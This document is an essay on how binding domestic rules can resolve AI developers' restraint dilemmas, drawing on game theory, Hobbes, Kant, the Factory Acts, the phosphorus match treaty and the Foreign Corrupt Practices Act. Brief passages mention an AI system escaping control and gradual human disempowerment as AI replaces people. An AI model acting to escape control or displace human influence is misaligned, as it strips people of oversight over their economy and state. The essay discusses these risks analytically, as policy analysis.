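# Domestic regulation as a way to turn AI companies' restraint dilemmas into collective decisions

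## How a binding rule changes what a firm can afford to do

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers, researchers, computing hardware and investment. Some of them also warn that the technology could do serious harm. Restraint, for a company or a state, means forgoing, delaying or limiting an AI activity that it could carry out, for the sake of safety or human control. Even without competitors, a company that restrains itself loses time to testing and revenue from products it does not build. Competition adds a competitive penalty, which is whatever the restrained party loses to rivals that do not restrain themselves. Companies face a restraint dilemma when all of them would prefer general restraint, but each does better by not restraining itself, whatever the others do.

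Domestic regulation is one proposed way to resolve AI companies' restraint dilemmas. A state can impose a binding rule, meaning a legal duty on every covered firm, backed by detection and a sanction. If the rule works, no covered firm gains by carrying on while the others hold back. A public body with authority over all the firms also makes one collective decision, instead of each firm deciding for itself while considering what the others might do. Legislatures imposed such rules on factory hours in the nineteenth century and on foreign bribery in the twentieth, and AI companies asked for something similar in 2026.

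### "If we stop, others will not"

A company under competitive pressure can defend carrying on by saying that if it stops, others will not. This is only a prediction, and much more would have to be true for it to excuse the company.

The forecast that rivals would go ahead anyway can justify a company in continuing only if it is correct and the rivals' work would cause the same harm, about as bad and about as soon. A company whose withdrawal would have delayed a dangerous system by two years would have made a difference, even if someone eventually built the system. The company must also have had no option between carrying on as before and stopping completely. Such options include slowing down, publicly offering to stop if named rivals do, and asking the legislature to stop everyone. A company that lobbied against a rule for its whole industry has little ground to complain that nothing binds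 its rivals.

Even if all of that holds, the excuse still rests on the moral premise that an act is excusable because it makes no difference to the outcome. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this premise, and *Making No Difference* (2019), a page of notes for a Pomona College ethics course, illustrates it with a job in a chemical weapons laboratory. It would be better if nobody did such work, but someone else will take the job if you turn it down. In a similar puzzle from climate ethics, Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, asks whether anyone has a reason to skip a leisure drive in a gas-guzzling car, given that the climate will change just the same.

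The driver makes no difference because one car is such a small part of the whole, while the chemist makes none because a replacement is available. Only a few companies, the frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models, so none of them can argue that it is too small to matter. They can still argue that, like the chemist, they would be replaced, but that is an empirical claim about how close the next competitor is and how much of the work it would take over.

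Later notes from the same course, Pomona College (2021), contain two replies to the premise itself. The first is that a supporter who stays home because the party always loses makes the party look a little more hopeless to the next supporter, so an act that seems to make no difference has some effect. The second is that it can be unfair not to do one's part even when doing it would change nothing. The first reply is especially strong for companies, since each is one of the "others" in its rivals' version of the excuse, and by carrying on it gives them part of their evidence that nobody will stop.

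### Two firms and a fine

An example with invented numbers illustrates the pressure. Two firms, A and B, each choose between restraining themselves and racing, which means developing as fast as they can. Higher numbers are better for the firm, and each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore A's best choice in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although they would each have gotten 3 if both had restrained.

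If a state forbids racing, a firm that races pays an average fine of *pF*, where *p* is the probability that an inspector detects the breach and *F* is the fine. Racing is worth exactly 1 more than restraint whatever the other firm does, so restraint becomes the better choice once *pF* exceeds 1. With a 25% chance of detection, the fine must exceed 4. A fine of 6 makes the expected penalty 1.5. Racing then yields 2.5 instead of 4 against a restrained rival, which is less than the 3 from restraint, and −0.5 against a racing rival, which is less than the 0 from restraint. Both firms therefore choose restraint, and each receives 3 without paying a fine.

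At 25% detection, that fine has to be larger than everything a lone racer earns in the example, so a firm might be unable to pay it. A firm that expects to go bankrupt at some lower figure has little reason to fear the rest. Doubling the chance of detection halves the fine the state needs, to anything above 2. Inspectors with access to the firms can thus make it possible to deter racing with a fine small enough to collect.

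The arithmetic also depends on an inspector being able to tell racing from restraint. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, doubted this in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They noted that regulators who cannot assess how risky a system is may be too strict or too lax, and that firms may neglect safety without meaning to, or without anyone being able to tell whether they broke an agreement. But they thought rules of this general kind had worked elsewhere. Speed to market is valuable in pharmaceuticals too, yet drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety. The researchers thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and market forces had together raised the minimum level of safety.

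### Players who want a rule they will not follow alone

The best-known illustration of a group in this position comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). It begins with a 1969 *Newsweek* report on why ice hockey players went without helmets, written after Teddy Green took a stick to the head. Some players thought a helmet would make them less effective, others feared ridicule, and the star Bobby Hull cited vanity. One player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't "because the other guys don't". He added that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Another, Don Awrey, was so shaken by Green's injury that he announced he would wear a helmet from then on, but Schelling noted that he did not.

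These quotations come from a magazine, and nobody counted how many players agreed. A 2005 Taipei Times column, written when Schelling won the Nobel prize, made the stronger claim that players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret. If that is right, it isn't hypocritical to ask for a rule while still doing what it would forbid. In the two-firm example, too, a firm that races today gains 2 from a rule that binds both. Askell and colleagues gave the corporate example of Microsoft, which in 2018 called for regulation that would require companies to invest in safeguards on facial recognition. Those safeguards may cost a company more than they benefit it if it faces no liability for misuse.

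Schelling added that a rule can also change how onlookers interpret restraint, an effect the payoff table leaves out. A hockey player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, but a baseball player in a batting helmet does not, because the league requires it. Similarly, when a company chooses to delay a product, investors may wonder whether the product works. If the law imposes the delay on every company, investors learn nothing from it about that company in particular.

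A group's wish to be bound doesn't prove that binding it would benefit anyone else. Schelling warned that the people who organise a disciplined choice may be racketeers enforcing silence or conspirators building a monopoly. A price war is a dilemma for sellers but benefits their customers, which is why antitrust law forbids sellers to escape it by agreement. The 3 in the table is what each firm gets from joint restraint, and the table doesn't include what the public gets. That is a reason to give the decision to a public body, which can ask whether other people need the restraint the firms want.

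### Dilemma or assurance

A firm with the payoffs in the table would race even if its rival stopped, because it would get 4 by racing and 3 by restraining itself. If such a firm says "we race only because the others do", it is right that its rival will race but wrong about its own reason. The excuse would be true in what game theorists call an assurance game, or Stag Hunt, where each party restrains itself if it is confident that the others will.

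The example becomes an assurance game if a firm that races alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because rushed systems cause accidents that frighten away customers. A firm now prefers restraint if its rival restrains itself (3 against 2) and racing if its rival races (1 against 0). If A thinks B will restrain itself with probability *q*, restraint is worth 3*q* to A and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or *q* + 1, so restraint is better when *q* is above one half. In the original dilemma, restraint is worth 3*q* and racing is worth 3*q* + 1, so racing is better however much A trusts B.

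Weak enforcement therefore has different effects in the two games. An expected penalty of 0.5 does not change the choice in the dilemma, where racing still yields 0.5 more than restraint. In the assurance game, it lowers the trust that A needs from one half to one quarter, which may be enough. Schelling similarly distinguished outcomes that enforce themselves once people confidently expect them from outcomes that need coercion, an enforceable contract or a central decision. Communication alone may be enough to bring about the self-enforcing kind. The hockey players seem to have been in both situations at once. Ridicule disappears when everyone wears a helmet, but a player who believes that a helmet slows him down will want to take his off however many others keep theirs on.

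Askell and colleagues did not claim that AI developers face either a dilemma or an assurance game. They argued that competition could push companies to invest less in safety than the companies themselves would like, but they left open whether a race to develop AI would produce this problem and how bad it would be. Their definition of the problem is deliberately loose. It requires that each party do better by defecting given what it expects the others to do, rather than regardless of what they do, as an older definition required, so it covers assurance games as well as dilemmas.

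The paper lists five conditions that make cooperation more likely: confidence that others will cooperate, a large gain from joint restraint, a small loss for a company that restrains alone, a small gain for one that races alone, and a bad outcome if all race. Repeated dealings also help, because companies can reward and punish each other over the years, and a repeated dilemma may come to resemble an assurance game. Very fast progress would remove that help by making the race closer to a single round, and closely matched leaders have more to gain from a breach. The argument assumes at least a moderate advantage from moving first, which the paper treats as a pessimistic assumption because latecomers often do better by learning from the leader. The paper, published in 2019, is conceptual and has no data on how AI companies behave, so it can suggest what to look for but cannot settle whether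 they would cooperate.

Whether AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game matters less to a legislator than one might expect. Askell and colleagues observed that any change of incentives that solves the dilemma would also solve the assurance game, though the reverse does not hold. A rule with adequate detection and fines therefore works in both cases, while unenforced pledges and published safety plans rely on the companies being in an assurance game. The paper's examples of self-regulation suggest some caution about relying on that. The American nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, and one possible reason they gave is that the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real sanctions.

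### A rival the rule does not reach

Suppose a third firm, C, operates outside the state's jurisdiction. The state binds A and B, and both obey, but C races. Suppose also that C's lead cuts the payoff of A and B under the rule from 3 to 0.5 each, while with no rule all three race and each gets 1. A and B are then worse off than if the state had done nothing, even though enforcement worked perfectly. This gives the state a reason not to legislate, and a minister can argue, as the company did before, that others will not stop if we do.

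A and B together lose 1 under the rule, but a legislature might accept that loss to spare its citizens a greater harm. That judgment is plausible for AI because, as Askell and colleagues point out, many of the harms fall on people who neither make nor buy the systems. However, if C's system would replace A's and B's and do the same harm to the same citizens, the rule makes A and B worse off and protects nobody.

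Schelling used *k* for the smallest number of participants who gain by restraining themselves when everyone else does not. In the example *k* is 3, but the state can bind only two. If A and B had still received 2 each while C raced, *k* would have been 2, and the domestic rule would have left them better off even with C free riding. Schelling noted that in some cases what matters is the number left outside. If enough ships hunt whales without limit, whalers who limit their own catch will not benefit from doing so, however many of them there are. A rule that covers most of an industry can therefore be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on what the remaining firms can do alone.

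A binding rule may increase the number of companies outside its reach. Askell and colleagues wrote that private AI companies can generally relocate easily, so a national rule might set off competition between regulators without making development safer. Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that it falls under a laxer rule, whether by moving it, restructuring it or changing its legal form. Leakage is the share of the restricted activity that continues beyond the rule's reach because of the rule. Neither arbitrage nor leakage is necessarily large, and Askell and colleagues cite work finding that competition between regulators, together with international cooperation, can even raise standards.

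### States in the place of firms

The two-firm table can also describe two states. A state restrains by passing and enforcing a domestic rule, and races by leaving its companies free. If the payoffs stay the same, each state does best by not legislating, and both end with 1. Unlike firms under a domestic rule, the states have no one above them to collect a fine.

Both steps of this argument are centuries old. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes wrote that people without a common power over them are in a condition of war even when nobody is fighting, because nothing assures them of peace. He observed in chapter 13 that some would be "glad to be at ease within modest bounds", but they expand too because they cannot safely stand still while others do. They are in something like an assurance game that a few aggressors spoil. Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign whom everyone authorises to act for them and whose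 punishments everyone fears, since he held in chapter 17 that promises are only words unless force backs them.

Sovereigns get no such relief. Hobbes describes them as in the "posture of gladiators", with weapons pointed and spies in each other's countries. He did not think this a disaster, because rulers who arm against each other keep their own subjects safe and at work, and so spare them the misery of people living without government. Whether this reasoning applies to AI depends on the harm. A state can protect its citizens from many effects of a foreign company's haste, but not from an AI system that escaped control everywhere.

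Kant's *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) argues in its seventh thesis that people cannot establish a perfect civic constitution without also establishing lawful relations among states. Each state must expect from the others the same evils that drove individuals to found it. Hobbes thought the domestic solution was good enough even while rivalry continued abroad, but Kant thought the rivalry undermined it, because states waste their strength on arms and preparing for war. He expected states to form a league eventually, with a united power and common laws, but only after suffering devastation that they could have avoided through reason. This assumes that they survive the devastation.

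Neither author shows that states must face the same dilemma as firms, and Schelling's paper gives a reason to doubt it. He asked what happens when the many participants in a dilemma form two equal blocs, each making a single collective choice. The blocs may still face a dilemma. But each may instead do best by restraining itself whatever the other does, by matching the other, or by doing the opposite of the other.

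An invented example shows how the size of a bloc matters. Two states have five identical firms each. A firm that restrains itself loses 1 and gives each of the other nine a benefit of 0.3, so no firm will do this alone. If one state binds its five firms, however, each loses 1 but gains 1.2 from the restraint of the other four. Each is 0.2 better off even if the other state does nothing, so both states have reason to legislate without a treaty. If the benefit is 0.2 instead of 0.3, each bound firm gains only 0.8 from the other four and is worse off. The states then face the same dilemma as the firms did, because neither will legislate first even though restraint by all ten firms would leave each 0.8 better off.

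The example favors regulation because it assumes that firms care about total safety and not about which country is ahead. A government that values the lead for its own sake will see a larger downside to regulating. Still, a state with a large share of the industry also receives a large share of the benefit of its own restraint, so it is hasty to claim that a domestic rule merely moves the problem from firms to states.

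### Who could have chosen otherwise

A more basic question than the payoffs is where a decision is made. A locus of decision is a person or body that could have chosen otherwise, and whose different choice would have changed the outcome. The idea is close to the conditions that philosophers set for blame, which *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020) lists as moral agency, causality, knowledge, freedom and wrongdoing. Locating a decision requires less than assigning blame, because a body can be a locus of decision without having done anything wrong. It also requires that the different choice could have lasted, which is not on the list. Four working tests follow.

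- An available alternative: the person or body had another course that it had the power and the legal authority to take.
- Knowledge in time: it knew enough about the likely consequences while the alternative was still open.
- Ability to sustain the choice: it could have kept to the alternative under pressure from rivals, investors, voters or other states, for long enough to matter.
- Effect on the outcome: the alternative would have changed what happened, after allowing for what others would have done in response.

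A single firm in the two-firm table has an alternative and may well know what is at stake. It struggles with the third test because a payoff of 0 is hard to explain to investors year after year, and with the fourth because its rival keeps racing. A state with both firms in its jurisdiction can pass all four tests. Adding firm C makes the state's position more like the single firm's, though rarely to the same degree, because governments can bear losses that would put a company out of business and can bargain with other governments.

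Passing the tests does not show whether the body will choose well. Kant recognized this difficulty in his sixth thesis, where he wrote that people need a master to hold them to common laws, but that the master is also human and needs a master too.

The tests are hardest to apply where there is no single moment of choice. The main example is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in many small steps, without any seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) contrasts this with the more familiar scenario of a sudden takeover, and argues that competition will in time displace those who resist the replacements. A firm that gives a manager's job to an AI model, or a ministry that does the same with a caseworker's, has an alternative each time, but each replacement has almost no effect on human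 control. Almost everyone can therefore use the driver's excuse that their own contribution is negligible, which a frontier developer cannot use about its models. The problem is also hard to recognize in time, because the economy may grow and people may prosper for years while their influence shrinks. A legislature that waits for visible harm may by then depend on the systems it would need to restrict.

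## Factory hours and match-making, 1833 to 1919

In the early 1860s, pottery owners in Staffordshire asked the British government for a law on child labour in their own factories. Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, counted 26 firms behind the petition, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, and quoted the petition from the 1863 report of a commission on children's employment. The owners deplored the harm to the children but wrote that no "scheme of agreement between the manufacturers" could prevent it. According to Hansard's *Bill 55 second reading*, H. A. Bruce, the education minister who brought in a bill in 1864, told the House of Commons that the owners' reason was that only some of the employers would have consented to an agreement.

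Marx dated the petition to the start of 1863, which is probably too late, because according to Bruce the owners also asked for a commission of inquiry, and Collinge (1984), in *List of commissions and officials*, dates the commission from 1862. The signatories were a minority. A local history page, *Scriven's Report on Child Labour in the pottery industry in 1840*, gives the commission's count of 180 earthenware and china factories in North Staffordshire. If each firm owned one factory, about one in seven signed.

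About 11,000 people under 18 worked in the potteries, including 4,500 between eight and twelve. Bruce said their day usually lasted eleven or twelve hours under the best masters and sometimes fourteen under the worst. Many carried freshly moulded clay into stoves heated to 120 or 130 degrees Fahrenheit. The owners did not fully control these hours, because adult potters hired the boys themselves. Many potters idled early in the week and made up the time with very long days later. The commissioners reported that owners felt unable to stop this without provoking unrest and delaying their orders. An owner who wanted shorter hours therefore had to worry about his own workmen as well as his rivals.

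Marx reports that cotton manufacturers in Blackburn did agree voluntarily, a few years later, to shorten hours for a fixed period, which ended in about November 1871. The wealthier firms, which both spun and wove, used the drop in output to expand at the expense of the small employers. The small employers then urged their own workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised them money for it.

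The pottery owners were right that they needed a law, but that did not make them the best judges of what it should require. Bruce proposed the half-time system used in textile mills, under which younger children divided their time between work and school. Members of Parliament who spoke for the district replied that the owners wanted a ban on employing children under ten, and several asked for the rules that applied to mines. Those rules were stricter about age but let a child work full time from ten if a schoolmaster certified that he could read and write. School inspectors reported that many of the certificates were worthless. One found hardly any boys aged ten to twelve in Northumberland's pits or schools, because they had found work that the mining law did not cover. Parliament adopted the half-time system.

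### A rule that an inspector could check

By then, Parliament had spent sixty years learning how to enforce such laws. Marx notes that it passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 without funding officials to enforce them, and mills ignored them. The Factory Act of 1833 covered cotton, wool, flax and silk mills, and inspectors enforced it. With some exceptions, it barred children under nine from working in these mills and limited those under 13 to eight hours a day and those under 18 to twelve.

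Mill owners could place the permitted hours anywhere between 5:30 in the morning and 8:30 in the evening, and could split them up as they liked. An inspector who found a ten-year-old at a machine at seven in the evening could not tell whether the child was in the fifth hour of work or the twelfth, unless he had watched all day or trusted the owner's books. In 1844 the inspectors told the Home Secretary that they could not control hours under this system. Some owners who had obeyed the Act complained to Parliament about competitors who broke it.

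The eventual remedy was to set the times of day when work was allowed. According to the Peel Web, a history site, an Act of 1847 limited women and young people between 13 and 18 to ten hours a day, and in 1850 Parliament raised the limit to ten and a half but allowed them to work only between six in the morning and six in the evening. Marx quotes an 1852 inspectors' report that described this as a compromise in which workers gave up the ten-hour day in return for uniform starting and finishing times. The change was probably worth the extra half hour, because a woman still at her loom at eight in the evening was now evidence of an offence, so the same number of inspectors could catch more offenders.

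The Factory Acts Extension Act of July 1864 applied the existing factory law to six more industries, including pottery and match-making. The bill as Bruce introduced it also required owners to ventilate their workshops and limewash them every fourteen months. It barred match workers from eating in rooms where manufacturing went on. It allowed owners to make special rules for cleanliness and punish workmen who broke them, which gave owners some of the authority they had lacked. To ease firms into the new hours, it let eleven-year-olds work the longer hours of young persons for the first six months, and twelve-year-olds for the first thirty.

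A clause in the *Factories Act 1844*, reproduced by vLex, ended inspectors' power to act as magistrates, so they depended on local courts for convictions. A law could fail if those courts would not enforce it. In July 1863 Lord Shaftesbury, the leading campaigner for factory legislation, told the House of Lords that some 2,000 boys were still climbing chimneys despite an Act meant to protect them. According to Hansard, he explained that magistrates refused to impose the penalties even when witnesses proved the offence.

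Small workplaces were another gap in the law. About 600 of the children who cut fustian, a heavy cotton cloth, worked in private houses. In 1867 Parliament extended the factory law to manufacturing establishments with fifty or more workers, and a second law that August, reproduced in vLex's *Workshop Regulation Act 1867*, covered smaller ones. Without this second law, an employer could have escaped the limits by splitting up his workforce.

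### Whether the trade went abroad

In 1831 wool manufacturers from Scotland and the north of England passed a resolution against a proposed eleven-hour day, quoted in *Trade, investment and labour* (Zandvliet, 2019). They said the measure would raise their prices and so help foreign manufacturers compete with British merchants, an objection that no domestic inspector could answer. The economist Nassau Senior went further in 1837, arguing that a cotton mill earned its whole net profit in the last hour of the working day.

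British exports of cotton manufactures rose from £18.8 million in 1844 to £33.4 million in 1858, although Senior's argument implied that the laws of 1847 and 1850 would ruin the industry. The figures came from the factory inspector Robert Baker, and Shaftesbury read them to the Lords in 1864. According to Hansard, Baker also reported that wages had generally risen by about 12 percent although hours had fallen. This is good evidence that the laws didn't ruin the industry. It doesn't show that they cost the industry nothing, because exports might have grown faster without them, and an inspector had an obvious interest in showing that his work did no damage.

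According to an 1855 inspectors' report cited by Marx, Prussian factory workers worked at least ten hours a week more than their English competitors. British mills were therefore in the same position as the two bound firms whose rival keeps racing, but they stayed in business. The MP Sir Francis Crossley told the Commons in 1864 that he had regarded the first Factory Act "with great fear", but could now testify to its good effects.

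Later research surveyed by Zandvliet supports the same conclusion for other countries. The economic historians Michael Huberman and Christopher Meissner tracked five kinds of labour law in eighteen states between 1880 and 1913, and found that states adopted more of them while trade became cheaper. This is only a correlation, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that open trade made national labour laws impossible. Zandvliet suggests that governments acted alone against the worst abuses, and that common rules became more important as they turned to lesser ones. He also cites the legal scholar Kevin Banks, who thinks that fear of losing trade held back European labour policy for much of the century. Both the spread of these laws and Banks's claim can be true, because governments that feared losing trade would have delayed laws even if the fear was unfounded.

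### Legrand's appeal and the first treaties

Some reformers took the warning as a reason for international law. Charles Hindley, a member of Parliament who had supported the eleven-hour proposal, told a royal commission that labour conditions were as suitable a subject for a treaty as the abolition of the slave trade. Between 1838 and 1859, the industrialist Daniel Legrand pressed the idea in memoranda to parliaments and governments, including those of France, England, Russia and Switzerland, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. In an 1855 appeal quoted by Zandvliet, Legrand called an international labour law the "only possible solution" because it could help workers without disturbing competition between countries.

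He was wrong that it was the only one, as Britain's factory laws had already shown. But he had identified the difficulty that would occupy governments once they began to negotiate. No authority could fine a state for keeping its hours long, so other states had to threaten it or offer it something. According to Huberman, until about 1900 they mostly made threats, by restricting imports or letting trade treaties lapse. In 1904 France instead lowered tariffs on Italian goods and promised equal treatment for Italian migrant workers, in return for Italy's promise to enforce a set of labour standards at home.

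Attempts to include more countries had achieved less. Fifteen states met in Berlin in 1890 and agreed five voluntary resolutions on matters such as child labour and Sunday work. The International Association of Labour Legislation, a private body partly funded by governments, began work in 1901 and chose narrower targets, including the use of white phosphorus in matches.

### The disease and the patent

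Matches made with white phosphorus could be struck on any surface, but the phosphorus gave off fumes that could kill the bone of a worker's jaw, a condition called necrosis. It began with pain in the jaw, followed by inflammation and abscesses around the gums, and continued until surgeons removed the dead bone or the patient died. Shaftesbury told the Lords in 1863 that a surgeon in Vienna had identified the danger in about 1845. At the time of his speech, about 1,800 children and young people worked in the British trade.

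In 1900 the British government considered banning white phosphorus in matches but chose stricter factory rules. Earl Beauchamp, answering for the government in Hansard (1907), counted five cases of the disease in the first five years under those rules, two of them fatal. Another worker died in January 1907, but the disease develops slowly, and Beauchamp thought the man had probably contracted it before the rules came in. The Earl of Lytton, who wanted a ban, opened the debate by pointing out that the firm Bryant and May already made every kind of match the public needed without using white phosphorus.

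Ten British factories still used white phosphorus in 1908. The Home Secretary, Herbert Gladstone, said this was partly because a few manufacturers held patents that the others would need in order to switch (Hansard, *White Phosphorus Matches Prohibition Bill*). Price probably mattered too, since the Home Office had warned that a ban might make matches more expensive. Gladstone also confirmed that Norway and Sweden prohibited the sale of these matches at home but let their factories make them for export (Hansard, 1908). A British firm that switched by itself therefore risked losing customers to both British competitors and Scandinavian exporters.

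### How an import ban changed the bargain

Fourteen states sent representatives to Berne in 1905 to negotiate a common ban. According to Zandvliet, they worried less about its content than about whether their competitors would join, especially Japan and British India. When diplomats met there again in 1906 to turn the draft into a treaty, Japan stayed away and signalled that it would not ratify, and five other states then refused to sign. Germany, Denmark, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Switzerland signed. Gladstone told the Commons that he had instructed the British delegates not to sign (Hansard, 1906). Britain would join only if every other country that exported the matches covered by the ban also joined. Lytton pointed out that this promise was nearly worthless, because the United States was one of those countries and its constitution prevented the federal government from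 binding the individual states in this way.

The treaty reduced the need for unanimity. Its first article, printed in UK Treaty Series' *Accession of the United Kingdom to the International Convention Signed at Berne* (1909), required each party to prohibit the manufacture, importation and sale of white phosphorus matches. Suppose, with invented figures, that a box costs 10 to make with white phosphorus and 11 without it. If a country bans only manufacture, its own factories must pay 11 while importers can still sell boxes that cost 10, so the trade and the poisoning move abroad. If it also bans import and sale, every firm supplying its market must pay 11. Its exporters are still at a disadvantage in countries outside the treaty, but that market shrinks with each new party.

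A state also did not have to trust the other parties, because its own customs officers could turn the matches away. This mattered because the treaty had no enforcement body. Zandvliet recounts that Switzerland proposed arbitration and Britain proposed a supervisory commission, which Germany opposed as an infringement of its sovereignty. States promised only to tell each other what they had done. The same diplomats agreed a second convention, against night work by women in industry, but customs officers could not help enforce it because cloth woven at night looks the same as cloth woven during the day.

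Britain reversed its position within two years. Gladstone had hoped that better factory rules would be enough, but found that they would be expensive for the trade. The patent holders then agreed to license their processes to other British makers at a nominal price, so that an import ban would not leave the market to two or three firms. The Earl of Ronaldshay objected that all five recent cases had come from one factory, which suggested negligence there rather than a need for a ban. He also feared that the manufacturers would form a trust. Gladstone answered that only constant watchfulness had kept the other factories safe. The resulting Act, whose text is in the Irish Statute Book, banned importation and sale but gave shopkeepers until January 1911 to clear their stock.

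Britain joined the treaty on 28 December 1908 without waiting for the rest. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus* shows that Norway followed in 1914, Sweden in 1920 and Japan in 1921. Britain joined only for the United Kingdom, so India, one of the two producers that had worried the negotiators, stayed outside the treaty until the end of 1919.

The United States never joined the treaty. The federal government could not constitutionally promise a ban by treaty, but it clearly had the power to tax. In 1912 Congress therefore taxed white phosphorus matches at two cents per hundred, which was enough to make them unprofitable.

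### The preamble of 1919

The peace settlement after the First World War created a permanent body for such agreements, the International Labour Organization (ILO). The preamble to its constitution repeats Legrand's reasoning almost entirely, stating that "the failure of any nation to adopt humane conditions of labour is an obstacle" to others that want to improve theirs. Zandvliet observes that the ILO's members accepted this economic argument without asking for evidence when they adopted new conventions. The history of the British mills suggests that the obstacle existed for only some rules.

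The International Labour Organization (ILO) refused to let a state ratify a convention with exceptions for itself. Its director-general, Albert Thomas, explained in 1927 that exceptions would upset the balance between competing industries. He also pointed to the detailed enforcement procedure in the peace treaties. But a convention bound only the states that chose to ratify it, and the ILO had no inspectors who could enter factories and could not fine governments. The United States hosted the first conference in 1919 but did not join the organization until 1934.

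It had more success where it could build on the matches treaty. The 1919 conference recommended that all members join that treaty, and the New Zealand Herald's *Phosphorus in Matches* (1924) reported that thirteen more countries had done so, including China, India and Japan. According to Zandvliet, the recommendation is still the only ILO instrument that explicitly calls for trade measures against a harmful substance or practice.

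### Who could have decided sooner

A pottery owner in 1860 had an alternative and knew what the work did to children, but he could not have kept to shorter hours for long unless his rivals did too, and most of the district's children would have gone on working as before. Parliament could do much more, and could have acted earlier. Bruce told the Commons that a commission appointed twenty years before had reached much the same conclusions. Shaftesbury said that the country had not been ready, but Parliament had both the knowledge and the authority to act, so the delay was its own decision.

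Britain's position on matches in 1906 is harder to excuse. The government said it was waiting for every exporting country to join the ban, then joined while Japan, Sweden and the United States were still outside. That is evidence that it could have sustained a ban without them. The changes in between were mostly domestic. Manufacturers reached a licensing deal, and it became clear that better factory rules would be costly too. Ministers could have sought the licensing deal two years earlier.

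White phosphorus was also unusually easy to ban. It was one ingredient in one product, and manufacturers could replace it and still make matches. It caused easily recognised injuries to workers in the factories that used it, so a country that banned it protected its own workers whatever Japan did. AI is a general-purpose technology with no single ingredient to remove, since the abilities that make a model useful may also make it dangerous. Some of the harm can also reach people in countries that never allowed it.

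The Factory Acts are the closer precedent in this respect because steam power, like AI, was a general-purpose technology. Parliament regulated hours, meals and ventilation in one trade after another rather than steam itself, and took from 1833 to 1867 to extend the rules from textile mills to manufacturing in general. Legislators could work at that pace because mills posed much the same dangers in 1867 as in 1833, and the children injured in the meantime did not make the next law harder to pass.

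## The American ban on foreign bribery since 1977

After the Watergate scandal, Americans learned that multinational companies were widely bribing foreign officials. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977, which forbids American companies and individuals to bribe foreign public officials to win or keep business. Transparency International's *US pausing of foreign bribery enforcement will harm* describes it as the first law of its kind in the world. For two decades the Act put American exporters in roughly the position of the British mill owners whose Prussian rivals ran longer hours, because their foreign competitors faced no such ban. Other governments then adopted the same ban. In 2025 the American government paused most of its own enforcement, arguing that enforcement harmed American competitiveness.

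Foreign bribery is harder to detect than child labor because it usually takes place abroad and both sides want to hide it. Congress dealt with this partly by regulating companies at home. As Christensen, Maffett and Rauter explain in *Policeman for the World*, one part of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act makes it a crime to bribe foreign officials, and another requires companies to maintain internal controls. Prosecutors who cannot find out what happened abroad can still ask why a company's accounts show a large fee to an unknown consultant.

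Suppose two American manufacturers and a European one bid for a government contract, and the minister in charge wants a $1 million bribe. Before 1977, each American firm could say it had to pay because the other would. The Act removed that excuse, since either firm would risk fines, and prison terms for its executives, if it paid. But the European firm could still pay, and several governments let their companies deduct such bribes from taxable income. At a tax rate of 40%, the deduction would reduce the cost of the bribe to $600,000. The American firms could not escape the ban by moving a factory, as a mill owner might have done, because it applied to the companies themselves, so the bribery could continue only if foreign rivals took over the business.

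### What the ban cost American companies

Hines (1995) found in *Forbidden Payment* that four indicators of American business activity in bribery-prone countries fell sharply after 1977. He concluded that the Act had weakened American firms' competitive position without making bribery much less important. If he is right, the Act resembled a rule that binds some firms while a competitor not bound by it takes their place and does the same harm.

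Graham (1984), in *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, found no loss of exports. He compared the American market share in countries where the Act was reportedly an important obstacle to trade with the American share elsewhere, and saw no difference.

The two studies measured different things. Graham looked at exports, and a company that stops investing in a country may go on exporting to it for years. American activity might also fall because a country has become a worse place for everyone to do business, but that alone wouldn't lower the American market share, which compares American firms with their rivals.

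The size of the loss probably also varied between countries. *The OECD Anti Bribery Convention Changing the Currents of Trade* reports that Beck, Maher and Tschoegl found in 1991 that American business declined particularly where the United States had no regional advantage. A seller that is already the obvious choice has less need to bribe. If American firms lost a fifth of their sales in three countries and nothing in seven others of the same size, the average loss would be 6%. A researcher could easily miss that among normal fluctuations in trade, but the losses would be painful for a company that sold mainly to those three countries.

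A large early effect would also be odd because the government rarely enforced the Act. *The Political Economy of the FCPA an Exploratory Analysis* (2017) counts only 52 enforcement actions from 1978 to the end of 2000, or about two a year. Either companies obeyed the law despite having little chance of being punished, or something else caused part of the decline that Hines found.

Some evidence suggests that companies took the law seriously. In 1981 Congress's auditors, the GAO, surveyed 250 companies chosen at random from the thousand largest American industrial firms. The GAO's *Impact Of Foreign Corrupt Practices Act On U.S. Business* reported that the Act had led companies to strengthen their codes of conduct and accounting controls. Many companies also complained that the accounting provisions were unclear. A vague rule can cost companies more than a clear one, because cautious companies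 will also turn down deals that the law allows.

### Binding the rivals too

Business groups first tried to weaken the law. In *Amending the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977*, Brenna quotes a critic of one Senate bill who said it "guts the law" and that bribery would flourish. Brenna also quotes someone who wanted Congress to clarify the Act and called it a "self imposed constraint to exports".

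Congress kept the ban. Gutterman argues in *Easier Done Than Said* that a decade of pressure from otherwise powerful groups failed because companies would have had to defend bribery in public, which was harder than paying bribes. In 1988 Congress did clarify the Act and permit small payments to speed up routine official tasks. It also instructed the president to seek an agreement that would bind foreign companies. Many American companies supported this because, if they could not escape the ban, they wanted their rivals to face it too.

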